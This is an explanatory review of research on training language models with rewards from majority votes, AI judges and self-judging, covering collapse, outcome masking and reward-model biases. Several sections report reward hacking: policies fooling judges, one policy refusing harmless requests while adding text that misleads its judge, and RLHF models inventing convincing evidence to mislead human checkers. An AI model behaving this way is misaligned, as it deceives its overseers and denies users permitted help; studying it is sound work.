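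The predictions ranked the cases well by risk but put the chance of collapse far too low. The average predicted chance was 46%, and the actual rate was 71%. In 43 of the 44 wrong predictions, the simulation predicted stability but the network collapsed. For one confident network, the theory predicted almost no growth in the shared bias, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed.

This is partly because the sharing changes during training. In one network, protective sharing, measured relative to how strongly each problem affected its own answer, fell from 0.42 to 0.07 after one pass through the problems. But the ordinary networks changed much less, and Ding has no tested explanation for their unexpected collapses. A developer who measured a model before training and found it safe could easily be wrong. Nobody has yet tried these measurements on a pretrained language model.

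Errors can spread without every answer becoming the same. As a remedy, Ding added a bonus for giving + and − equally often across each batch. In the simulations, a large enough bonus prevented collapse and preserved accuracy. In the Transformer, the bonus kept the two answers balanced, but accuracy still fell from 82% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. The bonus blocked the simplest shared bias, towards a single answer, but the network drifted towards another pattern that affected many problems at once and was unrelated to the sums. It ended up confidently dividing the inputs into two groups of similar size.

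## What has happened when models were trained on their own agreement?

Ding's networks only compared sums of digits, but several groups have trained pretrained language models on their own majority votes for long enough to observe the later effects. Accuracy usually rose at first, sometimes as fast as when models were trained on correct answers. In many of the longer runs it later fell, and some models ended up giving the same answer to every problem.

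### Early gains, then collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. At each step they drew 32 samples for each of 16 problems and rewarded the samples that matched the majority answer for that problem. They did this on three sets of problems, repeated each run with rewards based on the true answers, and measured accuracy on three competition tests outside the training data.

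Two of the training sets were 12,000 problems from MATH and 919 from older AIME competitions. On both, majority-vote training reached about the same peak accuracy as training on true answers, roughly double that of the starting model. The third set was DAPO, which has 17,398 harder competition problems. On DAPO, the majority-vote model improved as fast as the model trained on true answers for a while. Its accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at 75% of what training on true answers eventually reached, and then collapsed.

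The majority-vote reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped at that same moment. After 1,200 steps, the policy responded to every prompt with incoherent text and the final answer 1. A developer watching only the reward would have thought training was going well.

At 16 problems per step, the peak came after 6,400 to 9,600 problems, before the policy had seen all of DAPO once, so repetition can't explain the decline. On MATH, the collapse came only after more than two passes. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO but stayed stable on MATH.

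Shafayat and colleagues suspect that hard problems speed up the collapse, because a policy can learn to agree with itself more easily than to solve them. When they trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, accuracy held up for three passes. But this also cut the set to about 5,800 problems, and in Ding's theory a smaller set is safer whatever its difficulty. The reward also settled near 0.9 early, which left the policy little to learn from. Shafayat and colleagues accept that a longer run might still collapse.

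In another run, they used the original model's majority votes as fixed labels. Training was much more stable and reached similar accuracy, so recalculating the vote as the policy changed was probably part of the problem. But the earlier run of 1,024 updates by He and colleagues showed that training on fixed votes can also fail if it continues long enough.

### Would another reward or better settings have helped?

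He et al. trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five rewards that can be computed without the correct answers. One was the majority vote, and the other four rewarded the model for being confident in its own text.

| Reward | What earns a high score | How training went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A final answer that matches most samples | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Slow decline |
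| Probability | A high product of all the token probabilities | Very short answers |
| Token-level entropy | Little uncertainty about each next token, on average | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability per token | Repetitive text |

The last three failures follow from the formulas. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.81 for two tokens and 0.12 for twenty, so a shorter answer scores higher. Averaging removes that advantage, but the policy assigns a very high probability to a phrase it has already written several times, so repeating the phrase raises the average.

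The researchers also varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the strength of the KL penalty and the number of samples per problem, and nearly every setting ended in decline. When they combined the most stable settings for majority voting, the policy still collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data. They call collapse inevitable, but tuning one small model on one dataset isn't enough to show that.

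Other models lasted for very different lengths of time. With majority voting on DAPO, Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. A related Qwen model with prior training on reasoning examples kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout. Across seven models, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from training on true answers. He and colleagues therefore suggest choosing a model for reinforcement learning by its collapse step, and say this needs no true answers. But they define the collapse step as the point at which fewer than 1% of rewards are correct, and measuring that requires the true answers.

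To see how training affects a model's answer to a single problem, they trained 25 separate copies of the model, each on a different problem, for 100 passes. These runs used trajectory-level entropy, not majority votes. In 22 runs, training only sharpened the model's output, making the answer that was most likely at the start even more likely. In two runs the model's answer changed from wrong to right, and in one it changed from right to wrong.

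The experiment behind the thresholds of 128 and 512 problems did use majority votes. Every run had 600 steps with 32 problems per step, so the run with only 32 problems used each one 600 times. The policy's answers in that run soon agreed almost completely, but it kept its accuracy, and its KL divergence from the original model was only half that of the policy trained on 512 problems. He and colleagues think that a policy can memorise a few dozen answers without changing its general behaviour. Shafayat and colleagues saw the same stability when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Once the samples for each problem all agreed, they all earned the same reward, so the policy could learn nothing more from the rewards.

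### Correct reasoning, then the answer 1

The clearest record of a collapse comes from Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 7,500 MATH problems with eight samples per problem. Under majority voting, the average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. (The maximum was evidently 2, with one point for matching the majority and one for putting the answer in the required format.)

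By the last 50 steps, the policy answered 1 to nearly every problem, which was correct for about 2.4% of them. Shafayat and colleagues saw a different model, trained on different problems, also settle on 1. A likely reason is that 1 is a common answer in mathematics, so models would start out slightly favoring it on many problems.

The policy could still reason correctly after the collapse. In one problem, it had to find the sum of the positions of a graph's two vertical asymptotes. It correctly found them at −2/3 and −1 and added them to get −5/3, but then gave 1 as its final answer.

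Ye and colleagues explain this by noting that the majority-vote reward depends only on the final answer, while the KL penalty adds up over every token. Changing the few answer tokens therefore earns the reward with a much smaller penalty than changing a whole page of reasoning. Consistent with this, they found that the answer tokens moved away from the original model quickly and the reasoning tokens much more slowly. The policy in the DAPO run by Shafayat and colleagues lost its reasoning as well, perhaps because their KL penalty was only a fifth as strong.

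The fix, called outcome masking, leaves the final answer out of the policy update. Ordinary GRPO raises the probability of every token in a sample with an above-average reward. With outcome masking, the answer still determines the reward, but the update applies only to the other tokens. If most samples for 17 × 24 end in 408, training makes the reasoning steps in those samples more likely without directly making "408" more likely.

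Ye and colleagues also changed the reward, making it proportional to each answer's share of the votes, as EMPO does. To make the vote more reliable, they show the model's own solutions back to it in pairs and ask for just a final answer. Eight solutions form 56 ordered pairs, so the vote has 64 answers instead of eight, and the model doesn't have to write 56 more full solutions.

The table gives average scores over nine tests of mathematics, programming, instruction-following and general knowledge.

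| Model | Before training | Majority vote, best version | Outcome masking | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0 | 32.6 | 35.2 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.0 | 30.9 | 31.2 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 41.4 | 43.3 | 43.9 |

The differences between the last three columns look small because the researchers used validation problems with known answers to pick the best majority-vote policy from before its collapse. Without such problems, a developer might keep a far worse policy. In longer runs of ten passes, the masked policy stayed close to the one trained on true answers, and the collapse returned when only the mask was removed. Reducing the weight on the answer tokens to a quarter also kept training stable, but accuracy declined gradually at half weight and collapsed quickly at three-quarters.

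Using a bigger model delayed the decline in accuracy but did not prevent it. Over ten passes with majority voting, Qwen3-14B-Base rose from 76.3% to a peak of 79.8% on the validation problems, then fell to 75.1%. With masking, it peaked at 80.6% and finished at 80.3%.

A policy may still be able to get around the mask, which covers only the tokens inside the final answer box. A solution usually states its result in the line before the box, so a policy could in principle learn to end every derivation with "= 1". Ye and colleagues offer a proof that masking prevents collapse, but it assumes that a policy would have to change a large part of its reasoning, and here it would only have to change one line. They saw no such behaviour in ten passes.

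Their results also show a drawback of majority voting that average accuracy can hide. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the test questions without the answers, and report that its score, which combines two measures, fell from 36.9 to 35.1. The average accuracy of a single sample rose from 27.6% to 33.2% across the five tests, but the share of problems that the model solved at least once in several attempts fell from 46.3% to 37.0%. The model had become more reliable on problems it could often solve, but no longer solved some that it had solved only occasionally. With masking, average accuracy was 34.2% and the share solved at least once was 44.0%.

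### Does it work outside the Qwen family?

Many of the largest gains come from Qwen models, especially those with extra training in mathematics. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested majority voting on Qwen and Llama models with 1,024 training problems. Only the specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B made lasting gains in both mathematics and science. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B improved at first on science problems, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output.

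To find out what Llama lacked, the researchers then had an AI judge read the models' mathematics solutions. The judge found that Llama often reached the right answer through reasoning that didn't support it. So the researchers first trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B to imitate worked reasoning for 43,500 mathematics problems, and majority-vote training then raised its accuracy. Majority-vote training did not have this effect when the model had imitated only the final solutions to the same problems. The gains were largest when the model had also been trained beforehand on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text.

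This suggests that majority voting works only when the model's answers depend on its reasoning. But the evidence comes from one small model, and Ye and colleagues report better results for Llama. At best, majority voting raised the instruction-tuned version's average score by about three points.

Rahman and colleagues also trained on known answers after replacing some of them with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong, while Llama's performance began to decline at 50%. A policy can evidently learn from many wrong labels if they stay fixed and the rest are true, so the number of wrong votes alone may not determine whether training collapses.

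### How can wrong votes improve other answers?

He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the original model's most common answer was wrong and made up more than 40% of its samples. After 100 steps of training, the most common answer was still wrong on all 32. The model nevertheless became more accurate on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, two competition tests it had not trained on.

In a related experiment, they trained on six problems separately, rewarding mostly wrong samples, and two other problems went from wrong to right. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model was already close to solving those two, since they had also gone from wrong to right when it trained on them directly.

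*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, by Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), explains how a wrong vote can do so little harm. A training step adds up the updates from a batch of problems and applies the sum to parameters that all the problems share. With 64 to 128 problems in a batch, a problem's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the updates from the other problems accounted for the rest.

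The question is then whether the errors in a batch cancel out. Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into two parts:

vote update = (1 − s) · true-answer update + m

Here s is the fraction of the true-answer update that the vote fails to deliver, which mostly acts like a smaller step. The vector m is at right angles to the true-answer update and pulls the model in another direction. If R is the length of m divided by the length of the true-answer update, then

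R² = ε · (e²/g²) · [1 + (εB − 1) · ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1) · ρ_g]

where

- B is the number of problems in the batch, and ε is the share with a wrong majority;
- e and g are the typical sizes of one problem's error and one problem's true-answer update;
- ρ_e is how closely the errors of two different problems point the same way, from 0 for no shared direction to 1 for the same direction;
- ρ_g is the same measure for true-answer updates.

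The table gives the angle between the vote update and the true-answer update when half of the votes are wrong, e = g, s = 0, and ρ_g = 0.02.

| Problems in the batch | Errors share no direction (ρ_e = 0) | Errors as aligned as true updates (ρ_e = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 16° | 28° |
| 10,000 | 3° | 27° |

A larger batch removes nearly all of the harm from errors that share no direction, even when half the votes are wrong, but it hardly reduces the harm from errors that do share one.

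In five Qwen and Llama models, the measured errors had almost no direction in common at the start of training. For Qwen3-4B-Base, their alignment was below 0.0005, about the same as for a purely random reward, compared with 0.022 for true-answer updates on problems where the majority answer was correct. After correcting for the limited number of problems, Wilson and colleagues estimate that the cosine between the two kinds of update was 1 within the margin of error for all five models.

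They also compared different rewards on the same samples from Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Reward | Rewards that differ from the true ones | Cosine with true-answer update |
|---|---|---|
| True answers, with random errors | 20% | 1.01 |
| True answers, with errors chosen by length | 20% | 0.29 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Answer of one randomly chosen sample | 19% | 0.96 |
| A trained reward model | not applicable | 0.98 |
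| Length of the response | not applicable | −0.42 |

An estimated cosine can exceed 1, although a true cosine can't. In the second row, the researchers marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. That row has as many errors as the first, but its direction is very different because every error favours short answers. The earlier example of two AI judges with 78% agreement illustrates the same point.

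The effect also appeared on 134 hard problems outside the training set. The majority answer was wrong on 66 of them at the start. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, it was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as drawing new samples would produce by chance.

Even so, training on true answers raised accuracy more than training on majority votes. After 20 steps on MATH-500, the accuracy of a single sample had risen by 26.2 points with true answers and 23.7 with majority votes. Some of both gains probably came from better formatting, since the share of responses with a readable final answer in the true-answer run rose from 67% at step 1 to 84% at step 8. The accuracy of a vote among 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 84.5% with true answers but only to 77.2% with majority votes, because the policy trained on votes had mainly learned to give its usual answer more reliably.

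### Can both sets of results be right?

The runs by Wilson and colleagues lasted only 26 steps, or 6,656 problems. In the DAPO run by Shafayat and colleagues, the policy had trained on about that many problems when its accuracy peaked. The models and settings differ, but a run this short could easily miss a later collapse. Wilson and colleagues also report that the vote-trained policy's next-token predictions became sharply less certain after step 15, but they don't analyse that stage.

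Their formula also suggests why a larger batch stops helping once a collapse begins. While the wrong answers that win the vote differ between problems, such as 12 for one and 35 for another, the errors can cancel. When the answer 1 starts winning on many problems, each of those votes pushes the shared parameters the same way. Even the short runs showed a faint sign of a shared direction. The errors from different steps had an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for true answers. This might be the start of the shared bias in Ding's theory, but neither paper tests the connection.

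A model may learn more slowly from fixed labels, but they may also make it harder for errors to build up. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues replaced the current votes with those of the original model, which were almost as accurate but delivered only 63% of the true-answer update, compared with 98% for current votes. Shafayat and colleagues found that training on fixed votes was more stable and reached similar accuracy. Both findings can be true, since the first describes one step and the second a whole run.

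### Is checking an answer safer than counting it?

He et al. argue that a reward based on checking answers lasts longer than one based on the policy's confidence. They tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are hard to find but can be checked with a little arithmetic. The policy attempted 4,000 training puzzles and judged whether each of its solutions was correct.

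With this reward, two small Qwen models reached higher accuracy than with trajectory-level entropy. At around step 200, the policy began to exploit its own lenient judgements, and fewer of the rewards were correct. The share of correct rewards then recovered to just over half, while true performance kept rising. An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model rose from above 60% accuracy to above 80% with either of two checking prompts, but the base version learned with only one of them.

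Countdown is close to the ideal case for this method, and trajectory-level entropy is a weak comparison because it had already failed faster than majority voting on DAPO. Scoring the reasoning with a separate model can also fail. Ye and colleagues tried three reward models trained to grade steps of mathematical reasoning, and all three resulting policies collapsed within about 40 training steps.

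### What carries over to free text?

These experiments counted final answers, which cannot be done for a request for career advice, so they apply to similarity rankings only by analogy. In the direct tests described earlier, similarity rewards were unreliable for translation and summarisation but helped make answers to reworded questions more consistent.

On open-ended writing tasks, Ye and colleagues tested a related reward based on the policy's certainty about each token of its answer rather than on similarity between answers. The policy soon replied to nearly every request with three dots. When they masked the answer tokens, the policy kept writing, and an AI judge scored it at 4.04, compared with 3.52 for the unmasked policy just before its collapse. The masked policy's score also dropped early in training before recovering. Without a score for the untrained model, we can't tell from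 these figures whether training improved the writing.

A similarity reward has the same weakness in theory, since a policy that answers every prompt with the same paragraph would earn the maximum. That policy should be harder to learn than answering 1, because the KL penalty applies to every token. Raising one token's probability from 2% to nearly 100% adds about 3.9β to the penalty, while making each of 200 tokens twice as likely adds about 139β.

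But the policy could gain reward without going that far. A majority vote gives no reward for a near miss, whereas cosine similarity rises slightly whenever an answer becomes more typical. Vague phrases that suit many career questions would raise the similarity of answers to all of them. These errors would push in the same direction on every prompt, so larger batches wouldn't remove them. The most likely early failure is therefore a gradual drift towards generic advice, which would be harder to notice than a page of 1s.

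Outcome masking would also be difficult to apply to text such as letters or advice. In a mathematics problem, the final answer earns the reward, so it can be masked and the model can be trained on the working. The similarity score for a letter or a piece of advice depends on the whole text, so masking everything that earns the reward would leave nothing to train on.

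## What happens when a policy learns to please an AI judge?

A majority vote can only strengthen an answer that the policy already gives often. An AI judge scores answers by its own standards, so it can also reward a rare one. This helps when the rare answer is the correct explanation of summer, but the policy can also learn to give rare answers that the judge overrates. Suppose that 2% of a policy's answers to a prompt have a feature that raises the judge's score by one point without making the answer any better. Those answers would almost never win a majority vote, but with an AI judge and a β of 0.2, the best policy multiplies their odds by e⁵, or about 148, which raises their share from 2% to 75%.

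If the judge is a separate model that stays fixed, its standards don't change during training, but the policy can keep moving towards whatever those standards overvalue. If the policy judges its own answers, training can also change the standards.

### Training against a fixed judge

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on school word problems, in 12 pairings of policy and judge. The judge saw the problem and the policy's solution, but not the correct answer. The table shows how 150 training steps affected the smaller policy, which has half a billion parameters.

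| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

No pairing raised average accuracy by more than four points at any stage. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger policy gained 5.4 points. The smaller one made no clear gain, so the judge can't be the only reason it failed to improve. But its accuracy didn't collapse under this reward either, so the judges do seem to have caused the large drops in the table.

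Many of the accepted errors were ordinary. For example, the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a solution in which the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

Judges that were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones before training were fooled less. Wang had only 12 pairings of judge and policy, too few to separate the effect of the judge's own ability from that of its advantage over the policy. The runs also had no KL penalty to keep the policies near their starting point.

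A judge can also be too strict. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained policies with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and an abstention 0.5. At their normal settings, the judges accepted so many wrong answers that the policies never learned to abstain, so the researchers made each judge stricter until it accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers.

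One of these stricter judges was slightly uncertain about the capitals of former states. For example, it gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being right for the Roman Republic, but it accepted only answers that reached 98%. Among the 750 training questions, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 12 about such capitals, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama refused to answer 98% of the questions about 187 other former-state capitals that it had previously answered correctly. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it still got 94% of the refused capitals right.

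To check whether those few verdicts were the cause, they copied a judge's verdicts and changed only the 12 by hand. Under a more lenient standard, Llama refused 5% of the questions about unseen capitals of former states when all 12 verdicts were set to "accept", and 90% when all 12 were set to "reject".

The policy had also become more extreme than its judge. Across the four judges at the strict bar, Llama refused 62 to 95% of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted. The judge's slight bias against these capitals had become close to a rule in the policy, even though the judge never changed.

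Mistakes about single answers hardly spread to new questions. On training questions, judges rewarded their own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the gap was three points. This fits the earlier example of two judges with 78% agreement, in which scattered errors did much less harm than errors that favoured one kind of answer.

Yue and Vance then replaced the judge with a vote among the policy's own answers. If at least 20 of 32 samples from the untrained model agreed, their answer counted as correct, and otherwise only "I don't know" earned a reward. Policies trained this way did about as well on average as those trained on true answers, and refused only about 10% of the questions about former-state capitals. The vote measured only agreement between samples, so it didn't introduce the judge's doubt about this kind of question.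 The method also avoided the collapse seen in majority-vote training, probably because the researchers counted the votes only once and used a fairly strong KL penalty. It worked less well for one policy that was often confident and wrong.

### Can a policy fool a better judge than its own?

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a stronger judge would expose a policy that had learned to exploit a weaker one. The stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, labelled data to train smaller judges. The smaller judges trained the policies, and gpt-oss-120b then scored the results.

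When the smaller judges scored without reasoning first, the stronger judge's scores did reveal the problem, falling while the policies earned nearly perfect rewards in training. Larger judges only delayed this, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it.

Policies trained with judges that reasoned before scoring also received higher scores from the stronger judge, but higher scores did not always mean better answers. The researchers read about 100 answers from one of these policies and found that it was refusing harmless requests and adding text that misled the judge about whether the refusal was appropriate. The stronger judge was still misled after they rewrote its instructions to warn against this. On a public benchmark, another AI judge, GPT-4.1, preferred the policy's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

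Before training, a version of the reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers agreed with the stronger judge on 94.8% of pairs, yet the policy trained on it still learned similar tricks. The over-optimisation experiments by Gao and colleagues defined the gold model's score as the truth, but here the stronger judge was also wrong, which people noticed only because they read the answers.

### When the policy is its own judge

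The best-known attempt to let a model train on its own judgements is Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They began by training Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer out of five. They kept only scoring examples that matched human rankings. Each later round had three steps:

1. The model wrote four answers to each new prompt.
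2. It scored every answer three times, and the researchers averaged the scores.
3. The highest and lowest scorers became a training pair for Direct Preference Optimization.

The new model then wrote and judged the answers for the next round.

| Model | Agreement with human rankings, by pair | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the human examples | 78.7% | 9.9% | 1.0 |
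| After one round of self-judging | 80.4% | 15.4% | 1.4 |
| After two rounds | 81.7% | 20.4% | 2.3 |

(The last column compares each model's answer length with the first model's.)

Yuan and colleagues describe the improvement in both writing and judging as "a kind of virtuous circle". The evidence is stronger for writing than for judging. GPT-4 judged the wins in the table, but the researchers also preferred the later models in a blind test on 50 prompts. Answers more than doubled in length, which the researchers say may have contributed to the gains. They also say that the gains would probably level off, and that they hadn't established whether reward hacking could occur.

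The evidence that the model became a better judge is weaker. The human-ranked scoring examples had raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-judging added only three points, bringing it to 81.7%. Exact-order agreement ended at 14.3%, although random ordering should match more than 20% of the time with an average of 2.85 answers per prompt. The model probably gave many answers tied scores, and the 81.7% probably excludes those ties. The test also used a fixed set of answers from an existing dataset, so it couldn't show whether the model still judged its own new answers accurately.

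Later work found that self-judgements were often unstable. *CREAM* (2024) compared how two successive versions of a self-rewarding Llama-3 model ranked the same answers. Their agreement averaged −0.22, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. They agreed on both the best and the worst answer only 3% of the time. Rankings this different can't both be good guides to quality. However, this model ranked answers by its own probabilities instead of using a judging prompt, so the result doesn't apply directly to the original method.

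*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) compared the preferences a model stated when asked to judge with those implied by the same model's probabilities. The two conflicted on about half of the samples, roughly as often as they would by chance, and further rounds did little to reduce the conflict.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper, reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It proves that repeated rounds of training can overcome a poor start that would probably make a single round fail. In the early rounds, though, the model rewards its own high-confidence outputs, a form of sharpening, rather than fitting an outside preference. The proof therefore explains why such training can become stable, but doesn't show that people will like the resulting answers.

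In newer systems, the model also writes and revises the criteria for judging. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) connects these systems to self-rewarding models and describes the risk of feedback loops and drifting criteria.

### More convincing, but no more correct

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (July 2026), Zhou measured what the early self-rewarding work had left open. Qwen3 models answered school maths problems, judged their own answers without seeing the correct ones, and trained on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. A separate check compared each final answer with the correct one. Neither the policy nor the judge saw the result, so training couldn't exploit the check.

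After two rounds, the 4-billion-parameter model accepted 93.8% of its answers, up from 71.6%. True accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

The gap between judged and true accuracy depends on two kinds of mistake:

gap = (1 − a) · f − a · m

Here a is the policy's accuracy, f is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m is the share of right answers that it rejects. Before training, a was 20.9%, f was 65.1% and m was 3.6%, so the gap was 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or about 51 points. Training widened it to 74 points, so most of the gap existed before the policy had learned to exploit the judge.

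Since f can't exceed 100%, the gap can't exceed the policy's error rate, so the danger is greatest on problems that the policy usually gets wrong. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by stopping the policy from reasoning before it answered. When the policy could reason, it started at 84% accuracy and the gap after training was only 8.6 points.

Zhou had the original, untrained judge assess the later answers, to rule out that the acceptance rate was rising because the judge had become more lenient. The original judge's acceptance of wrong answers still rose from 65% to 89%. The wrong answers it accepted had become shorter on average, so a preference for longer answers doesn't explain the rise.

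Judges that had played no part in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers. The acceptance rate rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge, from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge and from 57% to 77% for a larger Qwen model. Even when the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all had to approve, 55% of the wrong answers passed. Training on their joint approval made the problem worse. The policy learned to satisfy all three, and the share of the policy's wrong answers that a fourth judge accepted rose from 56% to 85%.

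When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model as both policy and judge, acceptance rose sharply in three of five runs and stayed about the same in the other two.

The proposed fix is to make the judge write down its own answer before it assesses the policy's. When the judge was only asked to recalculate, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to commit to an answer first, it accepted 1.2%, even though it could see the policy's answer. In a stricter version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer. When this version supplied the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers in the tests.

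A judge that answers independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself. This judge could solve 93% of the problems, so that rarely happened. It could also reason at length while the policy couldn't, which made the test unusually favourable. In a programming test, a weak judge did slightly worse after committing to its own solution, because most of its solutions were wrong.

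Even a reliable reward didn't make the policy noticeably more accurate. The method also needs a final answer to compare, so Zhou leaves open-ended requests to future work.

### Which biases remain in reward models?

Reward models can have biases of their own. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the top-ranked model on a popular benchmark.

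- All five preferred a confident wrong answer to one that admitted uncertainty. When the correct answer expressed doubt, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.
- When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, it favoured agreeing with the user 24 to 63% of the time.
- An older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them so heavily that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.
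- The position of an option in a list also affected its score.

They also found that reward models favour or penalise the writing styles of particular language models. They measured how probable each answer was under one language model compared with nine others, then checked whether answers more typical of that model received higher rewards. The average correlation was only about 0.1, but for some combinations it was between 0.2 and 0.4 in either direction. A correlation of 0.4 would account for about 16% of the variation in how the reward model ranked answers.

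Like an AI judge's preference for its own style, this affects training only when some of a policy's answers are closer to the favoured style than others. The correlations came from answers by 24 models, so the effect may be smaller among answers from a single model.

Fein and colleagues reduced the reward model's biases involving length, uncertainty and position by removing a single direction from its internal representation. This didn't work for the bias involving agreement with users, and they expect bias involving writing style to be hard to correct too. They didn't measure whether policies learn any of these biases.

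A policy can pick up its judge's biases. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports that a particular bias increased in two models that initially lacked it when they trained on a reward model that had learned it from biased data. In another measured case, the refusals of former-state capitals, the policy went further than its judge.

### Are people any harder to mislead?

Policies trained to please people can mislead them too. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to check answers from models before and after RLHF. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to check a program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers.

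| Task and reward used in training | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Change in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The models had learned to support wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the simple tests that people wrote.

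The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too long for the raters to read properly in three minutes. Even before RLHF, the raters misjudged more than 40% of the reading answers, where guessing would have misjudged 50%. The programming reward came from two easy tests chosen to imitate human checkers, not from human rankings. Still, the programming students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and made more mistakes. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people much less.

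It is therefore partly true that human feedback has the same problem. Depending on the task, between 71% and 90% of the raters made more errors after RLHF, so the policies were exploiting weaknesses that many people share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that a shift in the raters' condition could pass into the reward model and then the policy, though nobody has measured the size of this effect in real systems.

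AI judges often make the same errors. When one of four judges in the trivia study wrongly rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76 to 88% of the time. Policies trained with a majority vote of five equally strict judges still refused to answer 85 to 95% of the questions about former-state capitals. In Zhou's programming test, all three judges accepted the same wrong program 2.4 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. A policy that judges itself has an even more direct problem, because it may lack the same knowledge when judging as when answering.

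No study here had people and AI judges assess the same answers before and after training, so we can't say how much less human errors overlap with a policy's than AI judges' errors do. The best evidence of a difference is the policy that refused harmless requests. Two strong AI judges gave it high scores, while people reading its answers saw the problem.

People are less likely to notice a drift towards plausible errors. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check a few answers can be misled in the same way as their raters. Even a correct measure can miss a change if the measure is too broad. In the trivia study, the policies refused almost every question about former states, but their overall accuracy and abstention rates looked normal.

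Human rankings collected only once can't reveal any of this, because the raters never see what the trained policy writes. People are better at noticing drift only if they keep reading new answers and have enough time and knowledge to check them.

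## Which safeguards keep ranking errors from compounding?

Some safeguards, such as a strong KL penalty, a small training set and outcome masking, only limit how far the policy can follow a bad ranking. Others try to improve the ranking by bringing in outside evidence, taking labels from a second source, ignoring doubtful votes or asking people to label some pairs. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as it depends less on independent evidence. By that standard, the best safeguard is a check that the policy can't influence, but only some tasks allow one.

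### Checking votes by running a program

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich et al., 2026) adds such a check to majority voting on maths problems. The policy samples 64 solutions. For each one, a second language model, the verifier, writes a short Python program that solves the problem, runs it, and compares the result with the solution's final answer. A solution that matches counts as five votes instead of one.

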